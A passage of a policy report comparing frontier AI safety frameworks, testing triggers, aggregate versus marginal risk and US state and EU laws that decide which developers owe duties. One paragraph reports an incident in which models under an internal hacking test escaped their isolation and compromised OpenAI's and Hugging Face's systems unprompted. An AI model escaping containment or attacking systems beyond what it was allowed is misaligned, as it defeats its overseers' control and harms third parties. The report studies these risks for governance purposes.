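Magic has the clearest trigger. Once a model passes 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the company must add the full tests and safeguards to its policy before releasing the model or developing it much further. The threshold was fairly low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which nearly reached it with 48.8%, was released in June 2024, 11 months before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. A company improving at the leaders' pace would have had almost a year's warning, although a programming test is only an indirect guide to danger in biology.

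Magic also promised to test for dangerous abilities before releasing any model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance". A company that trails its competitors might never meet that condition, because the frontier keeps moving. The fixed score makes Magic's promise much stronger.

In its announcement, Naver described quarterly assessments of the most capable systems as its practice, but in the framework itself, Naver (2024) called them a goal. It set no evaluation cycle for "hyper-scale" AI, the class below frontier AI. Naver also did not state which class its HyperCLOVA X models belonged to, so outsiders could not tell whether the quarterly assessments applied to any of them.

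### Why the schedule matters

Between two tests, a company's models can move well past a trigger. With METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows about 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three. If a model scores just under the trigger at one test, its successor could be more than three times as capable by the next six-monthly test.| Time between tests | Growth with a 3.6-month doubling time | Growth with a 197-day doubling time |
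|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.6-fold |

The trigger has to be low enough to allow for both this growth and the safeguards' lead time. The figures suit measures with no upper limit, such as METR's time horizon. A score of 50% cannot triple, so a company that uses percentages should look at how quickly its earlier models improved on the same test.

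Naver's sixfold rule would rarely have mattered under steady progress, since a sixfold increase takes more than nine months and three quarterly reviews would come first. The rule was useful for sudden jumps, such as the gain of about 15-fold between Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark. But Naver suggested using computing power as an indicator of performance, which would not reflect a jump that came from better training methods.

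Amazon doesn't test at fixed intervals but tests each frontier model before release. If a company keeps its model's weights private, this can protect the public as effectively as quarterly testing, because customers can't use the model until the company has tested it. Regular retesting helps with models already on sale, which can become more capable as people find better ways to use them or connect them to new tools. Microsoft gives this as the reason for its six-monthly tests.

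### How these promises fail

Some triggers for deeper testing have no numerical threshold. In its 2025 framework, Microsoft defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general skill, or better-than-frontier performance in most of them. Under that definition, a company behind the frontier could build a dangerous model without triggering the deeper tests. Microsoft dropped the definition in 2026 but did not replace it, so readers cannot tell what result now leads to deeper testing. The company argues that descriptions in words are more flexible while the science is young. That is a better reason for leaving a number out of the danger level than out of an early warning.

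A benchmark can also become too easy. When most models score above 90%, small differences may come from luck or faulty questions, and a limit of 95% could miss large gains in ability. Microsoft avoids this by choosing benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. But it has to keep changing benchmarks as models improve, which makes old and new results harder to compare. Running both the old and new benchmarks on a few models before each change could help.

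Amazon sets its triggers at the point where a model becomes dangerous. For automated AI research, the threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks. A company that waited until then to prepare would start very late. Amazon would still withhold the model from the public, so it might lose sales during the delay rather than endanger its customers. But Amazon could already be using the model internally, thieves could try to steal it, and the company has not promised to halt development.

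Nvidia's trigger is even harder to reach. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, whereas the Seoul commitments also covered models that match them. Under Nvidia's definition, a model just behind the leader does not count, however dangerous it is. The framework's risk categories are broader, because a general-purpose model with a wide variety of "undefined capabilities" also belongs in the top category. A model in that category would need approval from an independent committee, but Nvidia could lower the category by restricting how people use the model.

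Nvidia's duty also leaves it a lot of discretion. The company has "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", but it decides when a pause is necessary. Engineering teams choose which safeguards suit their products, with more oversight for riskier models. Some discretion is unavoidable in a company with so many kinds of product, but a promise to pause until a named committee has approved the test results would be easier to check.

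A company can also rewrite the promise before it takes effect, as Naver did in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) contains neither the quarterly review nor the sixfold rule, and loss of control is no longer a risk category. The new framework concentrates on services such as shopping assistants and sorts them by how widely people use them and how much harm they could do. Low-risk services get safeguards before launch and further improvements afterwards.

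Edaily, a Korean news outlet, described the change as an expansion from individual models to whole services, which is partly accurate. Naver now combines its own models with other companies' models, and the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another. Naver also created an AI Safety Center in March 2026 and kept the board as the final decision-maker. But it could have added the new rules without removing the old ones. The old rules included a schedule that earned Naver one of its best marks from SaferAI and lasted less than two years.

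Microsoft also loosened its testing schedule. In 2025 it promised to repeat its deeper tests at least every six months, but since February 2026 it has promised to repeat them only after material changes to a model's risk profile. It still promises to run general benchmarks every six months. The company's change log describes the new schedule as "adjusting the cadence" to match emerging industry standards, and readers would have to compare the two versions to learn that the fixed interval was removed. A change log should give the old rule, the new rule and the reason. METR's template also requires a committee to approve each change at least two weeks before it takes effect.

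### Which triggers have taken effect

Anthropic, a leading developer, is the clearest example of a company keeping its promise, as it protected Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards it had committed to. xAI, by contrast, dropped the example limits in its draft framework after Grok 4 had exceeded them.

It is unclear whether Magic's trigger has taken effect. In December 2025, METR was still quoting the original policy, which promised the detailed tests for later. Either no Magic model had passed 50%, or one had and the company had not published the fuller policy it owed. The promise covers models at the end of training, including unreleased ones, so outsiders can't tell which is true unless Magic publishes its scores.

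Whether Nvidia has a frontier model depends on its definition of the term. In 2025 the company said it was not developing any frontier models. In June 2026 it released Nemotron 3 Ultra, which NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026) describes as "frontier-scale", though the phrase may refer only to the model's size. Independent tests reported in *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* put it behind the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so it was not a frontier model under Nvidia's own framework.

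Amazon does test its models under its framework. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) assesses one of the company's most capable reasoning models, following an earlier report on Nova Premier. But eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) reports that Amazon is cutting back several Nova models, including Premier, to focus on a new frontier model. Results for the older models will be little guide to how dangerous the new one is. Amazon's framework also has no lower trigger to warn the company before the model reaches a threshold.

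## Adding up many small risks

Even if every company kept its promises, the total risk could be too high, because each company mainly judges its own models. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Aggregate risk is the total risk from all developers' models. Companies behind the frontier have a reason to prefer the marginal measure, because if a criminal can get better help elsewhere, withholding a weaker model may stop nobody and only inconvenience honest customers.

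Marginal risks do not always add up to the total risk. Suppose two companies sell equally dangerous models. If either withdrew its model, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. Yet if both withdrew their models, the danger would disappear.

### How frameworks treat rivals' models

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it require weaker safeguards if another frontier developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. To use it, OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

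OpenAI could meet the last condition even after weakening its safeguards considerably. Suppose its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival, but eight times as many dangerous requests would get through as before. The condition on overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

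OpenAI also considers rivals earlier, when its internal advisory group weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models in deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions apply to lowering OpenAI's requirements, not to this judgement, so a rival's release could influence a decision without OpenAI announcing it.

These rules may soon change. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still using it on 1 September, and in *Path to Astra* it gave a model its first Critical rating for cybersecurity.

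Google DeepMind began comparing its models' risks with competitors' in 2025 and still does so in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It may also consider its protection of model weights adequate if other developers protect similar models no better. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The company involves outsiders only "as needed", so it may be the only one to check the comparison.

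Meta has moved the other way. Its first framework covered only "net new" disasters, meaning those that nobody could cause with existing tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains that those tools included other frontier models. Since April 2026, Meta has compared its models with a world that has no general-purpose AI, so a rival's stronger model is no longer a reason to take a disaster off its list.

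The change is incomplete, however. Meta kept the old "uniquely enable" test as one of two ways for a model to reach its most serious threshold. It also still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have existing resources, including AI models. If those people use a strong rival model, the study might show no uplift from a Meta model that is dangerous by itself.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own in February 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it may now justify going ahead partly by the risks that other developers' models pose anyway. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it has to publish more than usual:

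- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how the comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it sees in continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he called the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

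Some of the companies with lighter frameworks make similar comparisons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's 2025 framework took into account the open-weight models available at the time. Amazon builds its comparison with existing tools into the threshold itself, so a model that adds little to them never reaches the threshold, and Amazon has no exception to announce. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have to explain themselves when they rely on rivals' risks to justify a decision.

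### Ten companies with a small risk each

The simplest case is one in which each company's risk has nothing to do with the others'. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year:

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^10 = 4.9%

Each company can fairly call its own risk small, but the ten together are almost ten times as likely to cause a disaster as any one of them. The chance of at least one disaster is 4.9% in a year and 39% over ten years at the same rate. If one company stopped and the other nine carried on as before, the yearly chance would fall to 4.4%.

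The risks are not fully independent, because companies use similar methods and sometimes the same software, so disasters would tend to happen together. At the extreme, all ten companies would have their disasters at the same time, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be only 0.5%. But the average would still be one disaster every 20 years across the ten companies.

Accidents inside companies fit this case best. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during an internal test of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, so it was not running its monitoring on that model.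 The accident would have been just as harmful if another company had had a better model.

Loss of control works in much the same way. Meta expects misuse to come mainly through models that outsiders can use, but thinks loss of control could be about as likely with a model that only its own staff use as with one open to outsiders. A follower's model may be too weak to escape from anything, and its share of the total risk is then close to zero. That depends on the model's own abilities and on how well the company contains it, so being less capable than a rival's model does not by itself make the risk negligible.

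### When attackers can choose a model

Misuse is different because an attacker can pick the most useful model available. Suppose three models would give an attacker a 2%, 1.5% and 1% chance of success. If the attacker always uses the best one, the total risk is 2%, not the sum of 4.5%. Withdrawing either of the weaker models leaves the risk at 2%, and withdrawing the best one reduces it only to 1.5%.

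Followers' arguments rely on this case, which is sometimes realistic. Once anyone can download a model that is good at hacking, a weaker downloadable model gives someone planning a cyberattack very little extra help.

But the most capable model is not always the most useful one to an attacker. Safeguards matter too, as in this invented example:

| Model | Chance of success if the model helps | Chance of getting past its safeguards | Overall chance of success |
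|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Follower's | 2% | 90% | 1.8% |

An attacker who could use only one model would choose the follower's. Withdrawing that model would cut the risk from 1.8% to 0.4%, even though a model twice as good would still be on sale. This could realistically happen, since some fast followers' safeguards have proved easy to get past. A follower that says a better model is already available should therefore compare the models as attackers can actually use them, with safeguards on and at the price attackers would pay.

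The comparison can also change after release. If the leader improves its filters or withdraws its model, attackers may turn to the follower's. A follower that has published its weights can no longer do the same. Its release may therefore add almost no risk on the first day but a good deal a year later.

Theft combines both cases. Suppose five companies hold dangerous models privately, and each has a 2% chance of having one stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 9.6%. The damage from a theft then depends on whether the thief could have got equally good help from a model already available.

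### When the baseline moves

A third problem arises when companies compare each new model with the risk that people have already accepted. Suppose that a release may raise the total risk by up to 10%, and that the new total becomes the baseline for the next release. After eight releases the risk can be slightly more than double what it was at the start, although no single release added more than a tenth:

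| Number of releases | Largest total with a moving baseline | Largest total with a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 times the original | 1.10 times |
| 4 | 1.46 times | 1.10 times |
| 8 | 2.14 times | 1.10 times |
| 12 | 3.14 times | 1.10 times |
| 20 | 6.73 times | 1.10 times |

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It can happen quickly when many companies share the same baseline. If ten companies each released two models a year, and each of the 20 releases used its full allowance, a yearly risk of 0.5% could grow to 3.4% in twelve months. Real growth should be slower, since many new models add no danger. But the Forum warns that a single irresponsible developer could raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

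Security can decline in the same way. If each company considers its protection of model weights adequate because it matches what others do, no company has to improve, and any company can use another's cuts to justify its own.

A moving baseline also means that a follower can affect the total risk through other companies' decisions. Suppose a follower releases a poorly protected model with High abilities. Even if few attackers used it, OpenAI could treat the release as grounds for relaxing its own safeguards, provided OpenAI met its three conditions. The follower would not count this effect when it estimated its model's marginal risk.

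The dangers therefore call for different ways of adding up:

| Danger | Closest case | What one follower's restraint achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse through a service open to the public | Attackers choose a model; the baseline can move | Little, unless its model is unusually easy or cheap to misuse |
| Misuse of downloadable weights | Attackers choose a model; the baseline can move for good | Little if a stronger model is already out, but possibly a lot if not |
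| Theft of private weights | Independent thefts, after which the thief can choose a model | Fewer chances for thieves, which matters most when no equal model is available |
| Accidents inside companies | Mostly independent | Removes the company's own share |
| Loss of control | Mostly independent, with some common causes | Removes the company's own share |

Google DeepMind partly follows this division. It lists other companies' models as a factor in judging whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, but not in judging its safeguards for models that could speed up AI research, where it is also concerned about models acting against their developers' intentions. However, it allows itself to match other companies' security for both kinds of model, even though a second poorly secured company gives thieves another opportunity to steal such a model.

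### The case against limiting one company

Anthropic gives the fullest defence of considering what rivals do. It argues that if one developer paused to make its models safer while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would lose customers and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might end up less safe than if that company had continued. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

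Safety measures have a business cost. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it needs, and that the company paused training for about two weeks. A competitor that skips the monitoring can use that computing power to build a better model, or it can lower its prices.

Anthropic's argument works well for misuse, where attackers can use another company's model, but less well for accidents, because a company that pauses removes its own chance of causing one. In the example with ten companies, this reduces the total risk by about half a percentage point. The reduction disappears only if the pause makes the other companies more dangerous, for example by giving them the money and customers to train stronger models sooner. That could happen, but a company that relies on this possibility should explain why it expects the added risk to outweigh the accidents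 its pause would prevent.

Followers can't simply use the argument either, because it depends on the restrained company being more careful than its rivals. If a follower with weak safeguards withdrew its model, many of its customers would probably move to a leading developer with better safeguards. But some might switch to a downloadable model with no effective safeguards, so the follower would need to know where its customers would go. A follower also has less influence over how the leading developers do safety research, so the world would lose less if it paused.

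### Ways to limit the total

A fixed baseline stops risk creep because every model has to meet the same standard. Anthropic still uses one for part of its policy. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, it compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Meta's comparison with a world without general-purpose AI should have a similar effect.

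The Frontier Model Forum sees two main problems with fixed baselines. They could hold back careful developers while others release models with weaker protection, and they don't account for changes unrelated to AI. Testing against an old baseline also gets harder each year. To measure what people could do with the tools of 2023, researchers have to keep participants from using newer AI, which many search engines and office programs now include.

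Absolute limits are simpler in principle. A company promises that its models will not exceed a set level of risk, whatever its rivals do. This limits the risk from each company but not the number of companies. If each company kept its risk to 0.5% a year and the number of independent companies rose from 10 to 20, the total annual risk would rise from 4.9% to 9.5%.

A sector-wide risk budget would set a limit on total risk and divide it among companies. If a government capped the yearly risk from accidents at 1%, equal shares would be about 0.1% each for ten companies and about 0.03% each for 30. Equal shares would give a follower with weak models an allowance it did not need, but basing shares on capability would allow the leaders the most risk. Misuse would need separate rules, because adding up the risks of models that attackers could use interchangeably would overstate the total.

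The larger problem is that nobody can measure a yearly risk of 0.1%. Nuclear engineers can base their estimates on how often components have failed, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, AI developers mostly have to rely on expert judgement. A budget would be more practical if it limited something countable, such as how many companies may run a certain kind of dangerous model without outside supervision. This would be a crude substitute for measuring risk, and the companies left out would object.

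Shared incident reports would give these estimates a better basis. A record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. Five years without one at a single company rules out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 45%. Ten similar companies with the same record would rule out a yearly risk above 5.8% each. Ruling out a risk above 0.5% would take about 600 company-years, even assuming the models stay equally dangerous throughout. Companies therefore need to share near-misses as well, such as a model that gets past one layer of controls before another stops it. Near-misses are more common than disasters, so researchers can learn from them sooner.

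Companies have good reasons to keep such reports to themselves, since a published near-miss can help attackers and lead to lawsuits. They could instead report to an independent body that removes identifying details and publishes only the patterns. Small companies would benefit most, because they have few incidents of their own to learn from. But a company that does not monitor its models will have little to report, which could make it look safer than a company that looks hard for problems.

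Companies can also make their promises depend on what others do. Anthropic promises to delay its models if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If rivals are close behind and it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make such an argument, it promises to delay its own highly capable models until its protections are at least as good as theirs. By "highly capable", Anthropic means able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research, so most companies behind the leaders do not yet count.

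These promises make restraint easier, because the company does not have to hold back while careless rivals overtake it. But they depend on information about competitors, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little. A follower that catches up and publishes a framework with little detail would make this worse. Even if the follower's models were well protected, Anthropic might lack the strong evidence it needs, and then its promise to match competitors' protections would not take effect.

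## How laws decide who owes less

A promise that depends on what competitors do works better when someone can set the same terms for all of them, and governments have begun to try. Legislators who want to require less of less dangerous companies need a test for proportionality that a court can apply. California, New York and Illinois base theirs on the computing power used to train a model and the revenue of its developer. The European Union also starts with computing power, but its rules allow arguments about what a model can do.

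### Two limits in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training. At typical efficiency, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take nine to ten months to perform that many operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

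Under all three laws, every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about a new frontier model and report serious incidents. California and Illinois also require it to protect whistleblowers. Only a large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The main differences, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, are these:

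| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly from January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

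These fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hides an incident still breaks the law but does not face the same fine. Even for a company just above the revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is only 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Illinois went furthest by making third-party audits compulsory. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates failed to win the same requirement in California and New York. Under the Illinois law, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a company with a vague framework would pass more easily.

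None of the states sets the capability thresholds itself. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers. A company could probably comply with a fairly thin framework that touched on all ten. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it handles them.

The laws are stricter about changes to a framework and comparisons with other models. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If Naver had been covered when it dropped its quarterly tests, it would have had to explain why. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't dismiss the information its model provides just because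 a rival's model provides it too.

Companies below the compute limit have none of these obligations. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that such companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. New York's legislators included neither statement. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers only frontier developers, so it does not apply to a below-threshold claim from a company under the limit, although general laws against misleading customers and investors still do.

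### Computing power as a measure of danger

Computing power has practical advantages as a legal test. A company can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider with access to the company's records can check it. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, recommends using it as a first filter. The paper argues that a large training run should lead to notification and closer evaluation, and that the results should inform the choice of safeguards. The three states give computing power a bigger role, because a model below the limit never reaches the second step.

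The filter now misses some of the best models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, cites a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026). A reply points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more.

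One model above the computing power limit is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, so training other models below the limit would not exempt the company from the laws. But the duties to assess models under a framework and publish the results apply only to models that meet the legal definition of a frontier model. A Claude model trained with less computing power could be the best in the world at some dangerous task and still fall outside those duties. A new company that built an equally capable model with the same computing power, and had never trained a larger one, would have no duties under these laws.

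Followers benefit most from this gap, because they reach each level of capability later, when it takes less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year:

computing needed later = computing needed now ÷ 6^(years)

| Time after the first model | Computing needed to match it |
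|---|---|
| At release | 10^26 operations |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 |
| 12 months | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 15 months | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 24 months | 2.8 × 10^24 |

A company 15 months behind, roughly as far as Nvidia and Mistral were at their last scored releases, could therefore match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about a tenth as many. Progress is uneven and some methods help only in very large training runs, so the actual saving could be smaller or larger. Even if the saving were only threefold a year, such a company would be well under the limit.

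Z.ai is a real example of the problem. It published enough about GLM-5, an earlier model in the series that led to GLM-5.3, for outsiders to estimate the computing behind its initial training:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

A model's active parameters are the numbers it uses to process each token, or short piece of text. GLM-5 has 40 billion of them and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10^24 operations. Later training would add to this, but GLM-5.3 would have needed about 15 times as much in total to reach the American limit. If GLM-5.3 used roughly as many operations as GLM-5, it would be far too small for SB 53 to cover, even though it broke into six versions of Firefox.

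A company that downloads a strong model and improves it with little extra computing power would probably not count as a frontier developer in California or New York. Both states' definitions require the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the limit. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, New York's original law covered some smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs, a method called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause.

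A fixed limit can also catch too many models as large training runs become common. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators would have to cope with many more models or keep raising the limit. Kumar and Manning found that a limit set relative to the largest training run so far would catch a steadier number, around 15 models a year. But a model could then fall below the limit because someone else had trained a bigger one. The Seoul definition of frontier AI has the same flaw.

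California has to review its definitions every year from January 2027, but it might make this mistake too. The law tells the state's Department of Technology to recommend definitions that cover models and developers "at the frontier", and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. If the department raises the threshold for coverage as the frontier advances, it could exempt models that are already dangerous. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi, 2026), treats which companies the law should cover as an open question.

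### What revenue measures

Revenue is a fair measure of how much a company can afford. A compliance team costing $5 million a year would take 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales and 25% at one with $20 million. The revenue test partly addresses Gomez's objection that large laboratories could write rules their smaller rivals can't afford. It also exempts small companies from paying toward the regulators' costs, which New York and Illinois divide among large frontier developers.

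Revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a model is no safer when its developer has few customers. Free downloads bring in little money but can reach many more people than an expensive subscription does. Z.ai, which offers its models for download, reported revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) for 2024.

The test also applies with a delay. A company whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product may never qualify, even if it trains a very dangerous model.

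New York's original test would have covered that start-up, because it counted a company as a large developer once it had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced this test with California's revenue limit and cut the maximum fines by 90%. The original law had allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Training spending is a better indicator of risk than revenue, although it also misses developers that build more capable models for less money.

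The three states use revenue to determine whether a company needs a framework at all. A legislature could instead require every developer of a capable model to run basic tests, and use revenue only to determine how much paperwork each company must do.

### The European test

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the American limit, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

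Unlike the American laws, the Act lets a company contest the result:

1. The company notifies the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute limit, or of learning that it will.
2. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It has to support the argument with evidence.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the model stays in the class.

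The Commission can also classify a smaller model, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers benchmark results, training data, the kinds of input the model accepts, and how many people and businesses use it. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. These rules would let the Commission classify a model like GLM-5.3 even if its training run were below the limit. The Commission can also change the limit as methods improve, without a new law.

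For followers, the procedure is close to a legal version of the proportionality argument. The company bears the burden of proof, so it must do more than state generally that its models are behind. But the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the best models, as in the Seoul commitments, so a company could also argue that others have overtaken its model. The Commission could answer by pointing to the model's actual abilities. How it handles such cases will largely decide whether the European test depends on how dangerous a model is or on how it ranks against other models.

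The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the Act, gives two further kinds of relief. The first lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", comply in simpler ways and ask the EU's AI Office for help. They may also be exempted from some reporting. The usual EU ceiling for a medium-sized company is 250 employees, so few of the companies in the dispute over thin frameworks would qualify as one.

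The second kind of relief depends on the model. Signatories normally have to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks were acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no other known reason to expect more risk, such as weaker safeguards.

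This is the best of the legal tests for a company behind the frontier, because it compares the company's model with one that was safe rather than with the latest frontier model. The company would qualify if its model matched a safe one from 2024, however far the frontier had moved, but not if it matched a dangerous one from 2026. METR's template and G42's framework rely on similar comparisons.

To use the rule, a company needs to know a good deal about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it rarely does for a competitor's private model. Most companies will therefore have to use their own earlier models as the reference, which helps with small updates but not with a large jump like Meta's. Governments could make the relief more useful by publishing test results for a few safe reference models.

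### Where the companies fall

Amazon and Microsoft are far above the revenue limit, but neither has disclosed enough about its newest models to show whether they exceed the compute limit. Both also sell access to other developers' models, but hosting or licensing a model does not by itself make a company a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

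xAI treats itself as covered, since it has stated in its framework that it complies with California's law. It has been part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026, so the revenue of the whole group counts.

For Nvidia, Cohere and Mistral, the formula used for GLM-5 gives the amount of text that a model would need to reach each limit:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 operations | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 |
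|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 30 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Cohere, Command A | 111 billion | 15 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion | 41 trillion | 410 trillion |

Developers that publish the number of training tokens have mostly reported between 10 and 40 trillion. These three models are probably well below the American limit, unless their developers used several times as much computation on later training. They could be above or below the European limit. An older Nvidia model, Nemotron-4 340B, was above the European limit. It has 340 billion parameters and was trained on 9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

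Cohere told investors that its annual recurring revenue passed $240 million in 2025, and Mistral's chief executive put his company's at more than $400 million in early 2026. Annual recurring revenue differs from calendar-year revenue, but both figures suggest that each company's revenue was below $500 million in 2025.

| Company | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in 2025 | Above 10^25 operations |
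|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Not disclosed | Yes | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | Yes | Not disclosed |
| xAI | Yes, by its own account | Yes, with affiliates | Yes |
| Nvidia | Probably not | Yes | Yes, for an older model |
| Cohere | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |
| Mistral | Probably not | Probably not | Unclear |

On these estimates, the state laws require a framework from xAI but not from Nvidia, Cohere or Mistral. That roughly matches how far each trails the frontier, at least for the three with recent scores. The match is partly a coincidence, because the laws would exempt the same training run even if it produced a much more capable model.

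The European code covers more of these companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral signed it in 2025, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so Cohere's signature does not show that any of its models must comply with it. Nvidia was not among the first signatories.

### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a nonbinding accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and the White House was considering making the commitments binding.

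Two companies with lighter frameworks, xAI and Nvidia, signed. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. Cohere and Mistral did not sign either.

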